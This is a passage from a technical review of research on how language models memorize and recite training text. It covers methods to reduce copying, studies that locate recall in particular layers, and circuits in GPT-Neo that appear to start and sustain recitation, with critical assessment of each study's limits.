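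Chen and colleagues then trained the models to prefer paraphrases of memorized web passages to the originals. In the fully post-trained model, overlap in stories fell from 7.5 to 3.8 percent, but recitation on request also fell, from 28.0 to 5.5 percent. A variant of the method taught the model to copy or avoid copying as instructed. Recitation stayed at 27.5 percent when copying was allowed, and average overlap in creative writing was 6.3 percent instead of 8.7 when it was forbidden. Without this training, telling the model not to copy barely changed the overlap in its creative writing (8.4 percent).

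Some evidence on newer chatbots comes from scientific writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had several OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol, write papers from only the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data. A search for shared runs of 8 and 13 words, with unrelated papers as a baseline, found no sign that the models were reproducing the originals. Barmina and colleagues left out prompts of this kind, which identify a text without quoting its body. But the web contains far fewer copies of a typical conference paper than of a popular novel, so a request that names a famous book might produce a different result.

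None of these studies searches for long matches between a post-trained model's stories and all of the model's training data, though this is possible for models with public data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checked the output of OLMo-7B-Instruct against both its pre-training and post-training data, but it measured how many n-grams were new and did not look for long copied passages. Researchers could ask such a model for several thousand stories, some in the manner of a named author, and count the matches of 50 tokens or more. If the rate were close to the 0.4 to 0.9 percent that base models showed when prompted with everyday sentences, ten thousand stories would contain 40 to 90 long matches, many of which might be licence notices.

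## Where in the network does recall take place?

Researchers have compared what happens inside small language models when they recall text and when they don't. Some found the clearest difference in the lower layers, near the input, and others in the upper layers, just before the output. Researchers can't yet identify the weights that store a memorized novel.

### The last word of an idiom

Haviv and colleagues followed the last word of an idiom through the layers of four models: GPT-2 Medium and Large, and two sizes of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing text. They compared the idioms that a model completed correctly with those it got wrong and with short stretches of Wikipedia. At each layer ℓ they used the model's final read-out step to get provisional probabilities P_ℓ from h_ℓ, the list of numbers at the position where the word was due:

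P_ℓ = softmax(E h_ℓ)

where E is the table of numbers that turns the list into a score for every vocabulary entry.

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the last word of a memorized idiom starts at an average rank of about 3,000. By layer 20 it is close to the top, but its probability is still below 0.1. Over the remaining layers, the probability climbs to more than 0.6. For example, after "crying over spilt", "milk" becomes the leading candidate well before the model assigns it a high probability. Haviv and colleagues call the rise in rank *candidate promotion* and the later rise in probability *confidence boosting*. For the Wikipedia text and the idioms that the model got wrong, the two phases were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2.

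Individual idioms vary a good deal from the average. When the researchers grouped GPT-2 Medium's memorized idioms by how their predictions changed across the layers, 55 percent fell into a group whose last word already ranked high at the start. Confidence rose late in every group, but this rise may have little to do with memory. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applied the same read-out to memorized and unmemorized sequences in several models. In both, probabilities rose gradually in the early layers and sharply in the later ones, which suggests that the sharp rise is how these models generally arrive at an output. Memorized tokens did reach higher probabilities than unmemorized ones, often by more than 0.5, and did so well before the last layer.

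A read-out shows what a layer contains but not whether the model needs it, so Haviv and colleagues also removed parts of the computation. The output of an MLP is a sum,

MLP(h) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_d v_d

with d = 4,096 in GPT-2 Medium. Each v_j raises the scores of certain tokens, and m_j depends on how well the current input fits a pattern the model has learned. For 100 memorized idioms, the researchers set most of these terms to zero in up to three neighbouring layers at a time, and kept only the ten largest in each layer. The damage was greatest in the first layer, where every prediction changed, and fell steeply over the first ten of the model's 24 layers. In the upper layers the same treatment rarely changed the predicted word, although it could lower the word's probability by as much as 33 percent.

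This fits the idea that the lower MLPs retrieve the word. However, the test covered only memorized idioms. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing most of the first layer's MLP output would probably ruin the model's other predictions too.

They also trained a simple classifier to separate the idioms that a model had memorized from those it had not. For GPT-2 Medium, the classifier was right 84.6 percent of the time when it used the word's probability at every layer, and 79.5 percent when it used only the last layer's. Guessing would give 50 percent. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 84.0 and 83.3 percent, so including the inner layers barely improved accuracy.

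The two phases also appeared when GPT-2 Medium completed factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". But completing an idiom or a fact requires recalling only one word, while reciting a page requires recalling hundreds in the right order.

### Paragraphs and a head that attends to rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied recall of longer text in GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 100-token passages from its training data, the Pile. The model reproduced the other 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. The unmemorized group consisted of 12,422 passages for which the model's continuation differed from the original within the first eleven tokens.

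They then calculated *gradients*. A gradient shows how much the model's error on a passage would change if one weight changed slightly. If L is the average error on the 50 continuation tokens and θ stands for a weight, the score of a component, such as one matrix of an attention head, is

score = the largest |∂L/∂θ| among the component's weights

Memorized passages had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but a larger share of their gradient was in the lower layers. In their abstract, Stoehr and colleagues describe the lower-layer gradients of memorized passages as larger than those of unmemorized ones, but in one caption they call them lower. The sums for each layer in their appendix support a smaller total with a larger share in the lower layers.

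To find the weights most specific to memorized text, the researchers calculated gradients for the goal of making a memorized passage less likely while leaving the model's predictions for unmemorized passages unchanged. Head 2 in layer 1 stood out (counting from zero, so this is the third head of the second layer). They then changed only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients. Ten small updates to these weights removed the memorized continuations at least as well as updating all the weights did, with less damage to the unmemorized ones. Changing a random 0.1 percent of the weights did not work. The gradients had therefore identified weights that matter for reciting these passages, but the passages aren't necessarily stored in those weights.

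Head 2 attends mainly to rare words. In a newsletter notice from *Time* magazine, it attended most to words like "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", while other heads attended to punctuation and common words. To test this across all passages, the researchers ranked each passage's tokens from rarest to most common and summed the attention each rank received from the position where the continuation begins. The correlation between a token's frequency and the head's attention was −0.97.

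They suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its collection of rare words and use that as a key to look up the rest. If so, a name like "Dursley" might act as a key to a chapter of *Harry Potter*. But this is a hypothesis, and the correlation supports it less strongly than it seems to, because they calculated it over all the passages. The model had not memorized most of these, so the correlation describes what the head does with text in general.

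Stoehr and colleagues found more direct evidence that single words matter by replacing one token of the prompt at a time with a random one. In the *Time* notice, replacing "email", which comes about 20 tokens before the continuation, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. But memorized continuations were harder to disrupt than unmemorized ones on average, across 50 passages from each group.

The length of the exact match can also exaggerate the damage, because the count stops at the first wrong token. In a notice from *The Nation*, the original continuation begins "three actions in your inbox every week". After one change to the prompt, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then continued with the rest of the notice as before, but the exact match had a length of zero.

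The texts are another limitation. Although the researchers filtered out common boilerplate, their examples of memorized passages are still newsletter sign-ups, a baseball trademark notice and web-page code. Their own patching experiments, in an appendix, pointed to components other than head 2. Lasy and colleagues, who look for the circuits that start and continue a recitation, use the same small model.

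### Switching off attention

If recall depends on a particular layer, disabling that layer should stop it. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested this by disabling attention in individual layers of two GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). For each family, they used 15,000 passages from the Pile that the models nearly always reproduce word for word. The GPT-Neo models were given 150 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50 exactly, while the Pythia models were given 32 and had to produce the next 32.

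Because setting a layer's attention output to zero makes a model write gibberish, the researchers replaced the layer's attention weights with a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each position then attends only to itself, so the layer brings in nothing from earlier words, but its MLP and the rest of the network work as usual.

When Menta and colleagues did this to a single layer in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B, the model recited considerably less, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. The same change in the early layers stopped recitation, but it also made the model's text incoherent and lowered its scores to chance level. They conclude that memorization stems mainly from attention in the deeper layers. The pattern held for all six models but was weaker in the larger ones.

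In another experiment, bypassing attention in any quarter of the layers at once reduced exact recitation almost to zero. So attention in every part of the network is necessary for exact copying. The last quarter differs from the others in that the model still works reasonably well without its attention.

Small errors also reduce exact copying much more than they reduce a test score. If bypassing a layer made a model choose a wrong token one time in twenty, the model would reproduce only 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, of 50-token passages, though its answers to multiple-choice questions might barely change. Menta and colleagues also counted the share of matching tokens, but one extra word can sharply lower that score too. They checked how well the altered models predict Wikipedia text, and changes to late layers did little harm. A closer comparison would measure how often an altered model still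 writes the same 50-token continuation of an *unmemorized* passage as it did before the change. If those continuations changed just as often, the drop in recitation would not be specific to memory.

The paper's mathematics has a similar limitation. For a single layer, it shows that the change in the output at the last position is at most

(1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α) + an approximation error

where α is the share of attention that the last token already gives to itself, M is the largest distance between its list of numbers and that of any earlier token, and W is a simplified version of the MLP. A token that attends mostly to itself loses little when the layer is bypassed. For two neighbouring layers, a change in the lower one passes through the upper one, which can amplify it. This helps to explain why early changes are so destructive. But the result is only an upper limit, and it applies equally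 to memorized and unmemorized text.

In an informal test, the researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B a well-known prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model still continued the story coherently when they bypassed attention in a late layer. In the formal tests, performance fell more on language understanding, such as choosing the best ending for a short narrative, than on reasoning. So the model might get worse at keeping a story consistent even if its writing stays fluent.

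### A classifier trained on attention weights

Dentan and colleagues suspected that earlier results disagreed because researchers had mixed different kinds of memorized text. They used three Pythia models, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, to look for the kinds that a model processes differently. They took 64-token passages from the Pile and used the same 32-token test for memorization as Prashanth and colleagues.

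Pythia 12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each, so every passage produces 1,440 tables of attention weights. The researchers reduced these to one table per layer by taking either the highest or the average weight across the heads at each position. They treated the 36 tables as an image with 36 colour channels and trained a *convolutional neural network* (CNN), a common type of image classifier, to classify the passages by category.

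A CNN learns small patterns and detects them anywhere in an image. That suits attention tables, because the same pattern can occur anywhere in a passage. For instance, the diagonal line that marks a repeated phrase keeps its shape wherever the phrase appears.

Dentan and colleagues used the CNN classifier to compare 54 taxonomies. A CNN will confuse two categories that involve the same attention patterns, so a good taxonomy should lead to few such confusions. For each taxonomy, they trained eight versions of the CNN per model on 4,000 passages per category and tested them on 2,000 more. They judged each taxonomy by the F1 score of its worst category, so that it could not do well on the easy categories alone.

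| Categories, besides "not memorized" | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|
| Recitation, reconstruction, recollection (the taxonomy of Prashanth and colleagues) | 64.7 |
| Fewer than 50 copies, code, everything else (the best with four categories) | 72.8 |
| Guess, recall (the best with three categories) | 89.0 |
| Reconstruction, everything else | 87.7 |

Taxonomies with fewer categories have an advantage, because chance alone gives about 33 percent with three categories and 25 percent with four. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 100, the best three-category taxonomy scores 83.6 and the best four-category one scores 63.7, so the advantage doesn't explain the gap. The winning taxonomy also came first for each of the three models.

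In that taxonomy, *guess* covers passages whose second half is largely predictable from the first. It includes the counting and repeating sequences that Prashanth and colleagues call reconstruction, as well as passages that repeat themselves only roughly. Everything else that the model reproduces is *recall*. The exact boundary matters little, since replacing *guess* with the narrower reconstruction category reduced the lowest F1 by only 1.3 points and slightly raised the average, from 89.9 to 90.7. The data clearly support a split between repetitive text and the rest.

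The label "guess" can mislead for literary text. The opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* would probably count as a guess, because the recurring frame "it was the … of" makes up two-thirds of the words in each clause. But the pattern does not supply the nouns, so a passage like this combines both categories.

The number of copies in the training data did not help to separate categories, so recollection did not hold up as one. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, had already questioned whether Pythia really recalls text that it has seen only a few times. They examined the rarest 6 percent of a sample of sequences that Pythia 6.9B reproduced:

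- 54 percent followed a template.
- 21 percent were variants of text that occurs more often.
- 17 percent contained counting or repetition.
- 8 percent combined common patterns in a way that the prompt made clear.

By this account, if a page of an obscure novel appeared only once in the training data, Pythia could not recite any of it. Larger models may be able to. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers, the type of network behind all these models, need fewer repetitions to memorize a sequence, and that large ones can memorize one after a single exposure.

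To find out which layers matter, Dentan and colleagues traced the CNNs' decisions back to the parts of the attention tables that led to the correct category and no other. In Pythia 12B, the evidence for guesses was strongest at layer 6, where diagonal lines connect repeated stretches of text. The evidence for recall was strongest at the last layer, just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. Unmemorized text was most recognizable in the middle layers.

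The classifier found its evidence in these layers, but this doesn't show whether Pythia depends on the same patterns to produce the text. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is indirect and leaves out the MLPs. They also drew the passages at random within each category instead of matching them by genre. Memorized text includes a lot of licences and boilerplate, so a CNN could have learned partly to recognize those kinds of documents and partly to recognize recall.

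### Why the results point to different layers

Measured against the depth of each model, the findings are further apart than words like "early" and "late" suggest:

| Reproduced text | Method | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of an idiom | Reading out the prediction at each layer | The word is near the top by layer 20 of 36 |
| Last word of an idiom | Removing MLP output | The first 10 of 24 |
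| Web text and code, 50 tokens | Gradients | Lower layers, especially the second of 12 |
| Passages from the Pile, 32 or 50 tokens | Bypassing attention | The last quarter |
| Repetitive passages, 32 tokens | Classifier on attention weights | Layer 6 of 36 |
| Other memorized passages, 32 tokens | Classifier on attention weights | The last of 36 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A read-out shows the layer at which the model's final step can decode a word, but an earlier layer may have retrieved the word in a form that the final step can't decode. Gradients show which weights would affect the error if they changed. Bypassing a layer shows whether the model depends on it to produce the text, but a model can depend on a layer that stores none of the text.

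The studies also tested different components, since Menta and colleagues changed only attention and Haviv and colleagues removed only MLP output. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* proposes that attention heads carry information about which sequence the model is in, while MLPs hold the memories. If so, reciting a passage could require both a head that picks out rare words and an MLP that supplies the next word.

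Dentan and colleagues attribute the difference in findings to the texts used. They found that 54 percent of the samples in the dataset that Stoehr and colleagues used were code. Code has strict syntax and much repetition, so reproducing it would resemble guessing, which they associate with the lower layers. By this account, the upper layers that Menta and colleagues bypassed would matter for recall in the narrower sense.

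This explains some of the difference, but not all of it. The head that Stoehr and colleagues identified attends to rare words rather than repeated ones, and they had removed passages in which fewer than half of the tokens were distinct, which must have excluded much of the most repetitive text. The idioms that Haviv and colleagues studied contain no repetition, yet the lower layers mattered most for them. So the lower layers seem to contribute to recall in ways other than completing patterns.

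The results are compatible if recall takes several steps. Lower layers could detect the distinctive words in the prompt and retrieve what the model has stored with them, and upper layers could then determine the exact next token. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* proposes much the same sequence, also as a hypothesis. No study has yet tested the whole sequence on one set of passages in one model.

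Experiments by Huang and colleagues also suggest that recall may not take place in a single location. They trained Pythia models further on data that included new sequences until the models recited them. During recitation, the researchers replaced the model's activations at one position in the prompt with activations from random text, one layer at a time. Only some of the recited tokens changed, and the share that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation went on. The other tokens apparently came from the model's ordinary ability to continue a sentence, so a recited passage may contain words that the model didn't have to retrieve.

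### Larger models and fiction

The findings differ in how well they hold up on bigger models. Haviv and colleagues saw the two phases in all four of their models, the largest of which had 774 million parameters, but the later comparison with unmemorized text casts doubt on the second phase as a sign of recall. The rare-token head was found in one model with 125 million parameters. Work on Pythia 12B also found a role for lower layers but did not test for such a head. Bypassing late attention had an effect in models from 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, but the effect weakened as the models got larger, so it is risky to extrapolate to a model with 70 billion. The split between guess and recall held in models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, all from one family.

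GPT-2, BERT, GPT-Neo and Pythia all date from 2023 or earlier, and none of the versions tested was a chatbot. Stoehr and colleagues warn that models trained to follow instructions may memorize and behave entirely differently.

None of these studies was designed for fiction. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which one recited token depends on a particular position in the prompt and another does not. But a single famous sentence can't show how a model handles a chapter. Llama 3.1 70B would allow a better test, since it was trained on both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* but recites only *Harry Potter*. With passages from these two novels, a difference between layers would be harder to attribute to the contrast between ordinary prose and licences or code, though the two authors' styles would still differ.

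## What starts a recitation, and what keeps it going?

To recite a passage, a model has to start producing the stored text and then continue it token by token. Lasy and colleagues searched for the circuits behind each step in GPT-Neo 125M, the small model in which Stoehr and colleagues found the head that attends to rare words. They conclude that the circuit that starts a recitation can also keep it going, while circuits that only keep it going cannot start one. They found these circuits using Wikipedia passages, and the sentence pairs shown in the paper all come from short biographies, mostly of athletes.

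### Where the model leaves the stored text

Lasy and colleagues took about 16 million passages of 100 tokens from the Wikipedia part of the Pile and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. The model reproduced the remaining 50 exactly for 4,047 passages, or about one in 4,000.

They then shortened each of these contexts from the end and used BLEU to compare the model's new continuation with the stored one. BLEU is a machine translation score that runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of short n-grams two texts share. Unlike the memorization score, it doesn't fall sharply when the model adds a single word. A large drop in BLEU, with a threshold of 0.3, marked a *divergence point*, where the model's first choice leads away from the stored text.

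For example, the stored article on Franz Beckert goes straight from "who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics." to its references and a category for people born in 1907. When the context ended after "Olympics.", the model began a new sentence about Beckert's birth in Berlin. The BLEU score was 0.02.

At the points where greedy decoding leaves the memorised passage, the passage's next token was usually a close runner-up. Its logit was on average 1.36 lower than that of the most likely token, which after softmax makes it typically about e^−1.36 = 0.26 times as likely. With sampling, the model would therefore stay on the passage fairly often.

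The choice of one token determines much of what follows. When the researchers added the token from the stored text to the context, the model's next choice matched that text in 97.4 percent of cases, compared with 13.3 percent when they added the token the model rated most probable.

### Two sets of sentence pairs

Patching needs two inputs that are as similar as possible but lead to different behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model predicts "are", and "The key on the cabinet", after which it predicts "is". If moving an activation from one run to the other changes the verb, that activation helps determine whether the verb is singular or plural. Recitation has no ready-made pairs like these, so Lasy and colleagues built two sets from the divergence points.

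The *decision* set tests how a recitation starts. One context is "Kim Woon-sung (born …) is a South Korean fencer". The memorized article has a full stop next, but the model ranks "who" higher. The researchers paired this context with "Seong Nak-gun (born …) is a South Korean sprinter", which comes from a passage the model has not memorized and after which it writes a full stop. They chose each partner by using the model's own embeddings to find the closest unmemorized context that led to the right token. They then patched activations from the Seong run into the Kim run. If the model now writes a full stop after "fencer", its output follows the memorized article.

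The *continuation* set, which the paper calls branch comparison, pairs two prompts that differ only in their last word. "Fazalur Rehman (born …) is a Pakistani field" leads to "hockey", as in the stored text. "Fazalur Rehman (born …) is a Pakistani politician", where the last word comes from the model instead of the stored text, leads to "who". Patching activations from the "politician" run into the "field" run tests whether some of them can block a recitation that is under way. Patching in the other direction tests whether they can return the model to the stored text after it has diverged.

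### From 32,000 edges to 14

Every attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total that later heads and MLPs take as input. An *edge* is one component's contribution to the input of a later one. The percentages in the paper imply that GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 edges, so patching each one separately for thousands of sentences would take a very long time.

*Edge attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the edges together. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

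score = (z′_u − z_u) · g_v

where z_u is the output of u on the receiving sentence, z′_u is its output on the other sentence, and g_v is the gradient of the error with respect to the input of v. The formula multiplies the size of the change by the slope, as one might estimate how far a road climbs from its steepness at the start.

The estimate fails if the road is flat at the start. Suppose the error is z² and patching would change z from 0 to 1. The error really rises by 1, but the slope of z² at 0 is 0, so the edge gets a score of 0. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several points between the two inputs, a technique called *integrated gradients*. With five points, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the slopes are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The average is 0.8, which is much closer to the true change. (In the real method, the points are blends of the two sentences' embeddings.)

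Lasy and colleagues used this method with five points to rank the edges, then searched for the smallest number of top edges that worked as a circuit. They measured this with a *faithfulness* score. Let a be the result on the receiving sentence without patching, b the result on the other sentence, and m the result after patching only the edges in the circuit. Then

faithfulness = (m − a) / (b − a)

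A score of 0 means that patching the circuit changes nothing, and 1 means that it has the same effect as replacing every edge. The researchers required at least 0.85. In the decision task, for instance, the stored token's logit was 1.36 below the favourite's in the receiving sentences and 4.32 above it in the others, so a circuit had to raise the difference from −1.36 to about 3.47.

| Purpose of patching | Measured by | Smallest circuit |
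|---|---|---|
| Start a recitation | Stored token's logit minus the favourite's | 141 edges (0.43%) |
| Start a recitation | Stored token's logit alone | 1,923 edges (5.92%) |
| Prevent a start | Favourite's logit | 1,923 edges (5.92%) |
| Block continuation | Stored token's logit | 78 edges (0.24%) |
| Block continuation | How often the stored token ranks first | 14 edges (0.04%) |
| Resume a recitation | Stored token's logit | 141 edges (0.43%) |
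| Resume a recitation | How seldom the diverging token ranks first | 14 edges (0.04%) |

The number of edges needed to start a recitation depends heavily on the measure. The difference between two logits can grow because the stored token's logit rises or because the competing token's logit falls, and nearly two-thirds of the gap between the paired sentences came from the competing token's lower logit. When the researchers measured only the stored token's logit, the smallest circuit had almost fourteen times as many edges. They treated circuits with more than 5 percent of the edges as noisy and did not test them further.

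### Using each circuit on the other task

Lasy and colleagues next applied the decision circuit with 141 edges to the continuation pairs. Blocking reduced the share of cases in which the stored token ranked first from 97.4 to 12.9 percent, about the same share as when they replaced every edge.

Bringing the model back to the stored text was less successful. The same circuit raised the stored token's share from 13.3 to 68.9 percent, well short of 97.4 percent. Its faithfulness score was still 0.99 because the score measured how seldom the diverging token ranked first, so removing "who" counts as a success even if "hockey" doesn't replace it.

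The 14-edge continuation circuit did poorly on the decision task. It raised the difference between the two logits from −1.36 to 0.98, for a faithfulness of (0.98 + 1.36) / (4.32 + 1.36) = 0.41. The difference rose only because the rival token's logit fell further than the stored token's, which itself fell from 11.66 to 8.68, so the circuit can't be said to start a recitation. The rival's probability also fell sharply, so the patched model presumably ranked some third token highest in most cases.

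Circuit size accounts for part of the asymmetry. On the decision task, the continuation circuits with 14, 78 and 141 edges had faithfulness scores of 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73. The decision circuit, also with 141 edges, scored 1.00 when used to block continuation. A difference remains at equal size, but blocking is the easier task because it only requires some other token to rank first, while starting a recitation requires a particular token to gain on its rival by a certain amount.

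### Code, email and web pages

The researchers also built continuation pairs from other parts of the Pile: code from GitHub, emails from the energy company Enron, and pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. They did not repeat the decision task with these pairs because it would have taken too much computing, so the results don't show whether a circuit found with Wikipedia text can start a recitation in other kinds of text. The table shows how often the stored token ranked first.

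| | Code | Email | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored branch, no patching | 77.6% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Diverging branch, no patching | 9.9% | 19.6% | 5.2% |
| Stored branch, blocked with the 141-edge decision circuit | 9.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Stored branch, blocked with the 14-edge continuation circuit | 10.2% | 20.5% | 4.5% |
| Diverging branch, patched with the 141-edge decision circuit | 50.0% | 51.5% | 47.4% |
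| Diverging branch, patched with the 14-edge continuation circuit | 31.5% | 22.8% | 23.8% |

Both circuits blocked recitation almost completely in all three kinds of text. Neither restored it well, and the 14-edge circuit hardly affected emails. (The paper's appendix gives lower figures for this direction in its prose, apparently because it quotes the shares for the diverging token.)

Lasy and colleagues conclude that preventing recitation works across kinds of text, while inducing it depends more on the context. The contrast is milder for the decision circuit. Even on Wikipedia it induced recitation only partly, closing about 66 percent of the gap between the diverging and the stored branch, and on the other texts it still closed 48 to 59 percent.

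When the 14-edge circuit blocked recitation on web pages, the model usually did not switch to composing the other sentence. The diverging token ranked first in only 18.0 percent of these cases, compared with 82.3 percent when the researchers replaced every edge. In more than three-quarters of the cases, the model predicted neither the diverging token nor the memorized one. Lasy and colleagues consider the possibility that the circuits prevent recitation by promoting other tokens and do not specifically target memorized text.

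### Could the circuits have nothing to do with memory?

The Seong sentence is not memorized, so its activations can't carry any memory of the article on Kim Woon-sung, but they can still make the model more likely to end the sentence than to add a clause with "who". The 141 edges might therefore be a circuit for choosing between a full stop and "who". This circuit would trigger recitation here only because the full stop happens to lead into memorized text, and the model would use the same edges when no memorized text followed.

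The continuation pairs have a similar problem. Anyone who knows English would guess "hockey" after "is a Pakistani field", even without having read the article. The two contexts differ only in their last word, so a circuit could pass the test by carrying that word's identity forward. This would explain why 14 edges were enough and why they also disrupted code and email. Lasy and colleagues were also sceptical of so small a circuit, and suggest it may be only one critical piece of the full mechanism.

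Testing sentence pairs from unmemorized biographies would help show whether the circuit is specific to recall. If patching the same edges changed "hockey" to "who" just as easily in an article the model hadn't memorized, the circuit wouldn't be specific to recall. The paper doesn't include this test. It compares the circuits with random edges, which scored close to zero, and tries them on the other task, on other texts and with other replacement values.

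Beating random edges is weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested circuits that use the same ranking method on six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than removing randomly chosen components of the same kinds. But removing a different task's circuit hurt it almost as much. The difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points, because the circuits shared many of the same MLPs.

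Li and Subramani also found that the ranking method could affect which components a circuit contains more than the task did. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two ranking methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23. One of those methods, the one Lasy and colleagues used, gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56 for two different tasks.

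These results don't transfer directly to recitation, because Li and Subramani did not test it or anything like it. They also removed whole attention heads and MLPs, while Lasy and colleagues patched single edges, which allows a finer distinction. When Li and Subramani worked with individual MLP neurons, the circuits did become specific to their tasks, but each example used largely different neurons. Still, the obvious next check for the 141-edge circuit is to patch it during an unrelated task, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

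The circuits also depend on what replaces the original activations. Apart from using the paired sentences, Lasy and colleagues tried setting the activations to zero (*zero ablation*) and replacing them with their average over a whole dataset (*mean ablation*). For the decision circuit, the difference between the logits should have risen from −1.36 to 4.32:

| Replacement values | Difference reached | Faithfulness, calculated as above |
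|---|---|---|
| From the paired sentence | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Average over the decision contexts | 2.36 | 0.65 |
| Average over their unmemorized partners | 2.22 | 0.63 |

None of the substitutes came near 0.85. When they were used with the continuation circuit, the stored token ranked first in at most 0.05 percent of cases. The diverging token ranked first no more often, so the substitutes probably broke the model rather than blocking only the recitation.

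The researchers regard these failures as expected, because such replacements give the model activations unlike any it normally computes. That is a good defence for replacing activations with zeros, a known danger that Hanna and colleagues also mention, but a weaker one for averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes mean ablation as a way of staying close to the model's usual activations, though the 2024 paper notes that the choice of sentences to average over also matters. A better defence is that an average over many sentences blurs together different next tokens, such as the full stop after "sprinter" and the "at" after "officiated", so it can't indicate which token should come next in a particular sentence. Even so, the test shows that the high scores depend on carefully matched pairs.

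### A trigger and a store

Lasy and colleagues suggest that recitation depends on two mechanisms. A compact *trigger* determines when the model starts reciting a stored passage, and a *store*, spread across the network, holds the passage. The trigger would be easy to disrupt and the stored text hard to change, so a safeguard that disabled the trigger would be easier to build than one that erased the text.

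They propose this partly to resolve a conflict with earlier work. Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized passages harder to disrupt than unmemorized ones, but in the newer experiments, stopping a recitation was easier than inducing one. The proposed explanation is that the earlier study intervened on the store of memorized text, while the newer one intervened on the trigger for reciting it.

But the two findings are compatible, because one compares stopping a recitation with starting one, and the other compares memorized with unmemorized text. Lasy and colleagues also cut their contexts back until the model was about to leave the passage, while the earlier study kept the full 50 tokens. A recitation that is about to fail anyway should be easier to stop, even if the model has only one mechanism.

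Other evidence does suggest that recitation is easily disrupted by disturbances inside the model. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, researchers added random noise to the first layer of models from six families. The later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less well for memorized sequences than for unmemorized ones. The researchers also switched off attention heads one at a time and found that the heads that matter most for memorized text are in different layers in different families. So even if larger models have a trigger, it may not be in the same place as GPT-Neo's.

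The experiments on GPT-Neo test one token at a time, so they can't show what sustains a recitation over a whole paragraph. Huang and colleagues came closer by training two copies of Pythia 160M from the same checkpoint, one taught to recite new sequences and the other trained without them. They gave both copies the opening of a sequence and moved activations from the copy that had memorized it into the one that had not.

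With activations from the last layer, the second copy produced the right next token 85 percent of the time, as expected, since the model has nearly settled on that token by then. But the copy rarely got further than one or two tokens, and almost never produced four. The opening evidently doesn't produce a single activation that contains the rest of the passage. The model has to draw on its weights again at every step, and the second copy's weights did not contain the sequence.

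*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment on training. It trained a model for 50 passes over 2,000 documents but left some tokens out of the error calculation, so the model never learned to predict them in that context. Most recitations did not continue past the first omitted token. In the version that omitted every third token, 94.1 percent of recitations first went wrong at an omitted token, compared with about a third expected by chance.

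These experiments suggest that the text already recited keeps a recitation going. Each token the model writes becomes part of the context, and the longer context makes the next stored token likely. One wrong token can stop the recitation, as "politician" does after "is a Pakistani", and supplying the right one restores it. Lemley and Cooper describe the same process in the recitation of *Harry Potter*, where they found that the book's next token was nearly always far more probable than any alternative. There may still be a trigger, but the model would not need a separate mechanism to continue the recitation.

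### Entering and leaving a known text in a story

In a story, a recalled passage would have a point of entry, where the model moves from its own sentence into a stored one, and a point of exit. Suppose the story about Ines has reached "It was the". The next words could be "kind of evening" or "best of times". A researcher could stop the story after each word, sample a thousand continuations and count how many follow Dickens for the next 30 tokens. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

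| The story so far ends with | Continuations that follow Dickens |
|---|---|
| "It was the" | 1% |
| "It was the best" | 40% |
| "It was the best of times, it" | 97% |
| "It was the best of times, it was the worst of tides" | 10% |

Here the model starts reciting the novel at "best" and most likely departs from it at "tides". Under sampling, a divergence point is a place where the chance of reciting changes sharply, not a fixed border. The last row shows why the end of a recitation is hard to define. In one continuation out of ten, the model goes on to "the age of wisdom", and a reader would say that it had changed one word of Dickens and kept reciting. Scores such as BLEU allow for small changes, but someone still has to choose the score that counts as recitation.

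Partly memorized passages suggest that once a model departs from the memorized text, it usually doesn't return to it. According to *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), when a model reproduced half of a continuation, the matching tokens were mostly the first half and not scattered throughout. However, the study compared tokens position by position, so if a model added one word and then resumed reciting, the shifted text would also have counted as a mismatch.

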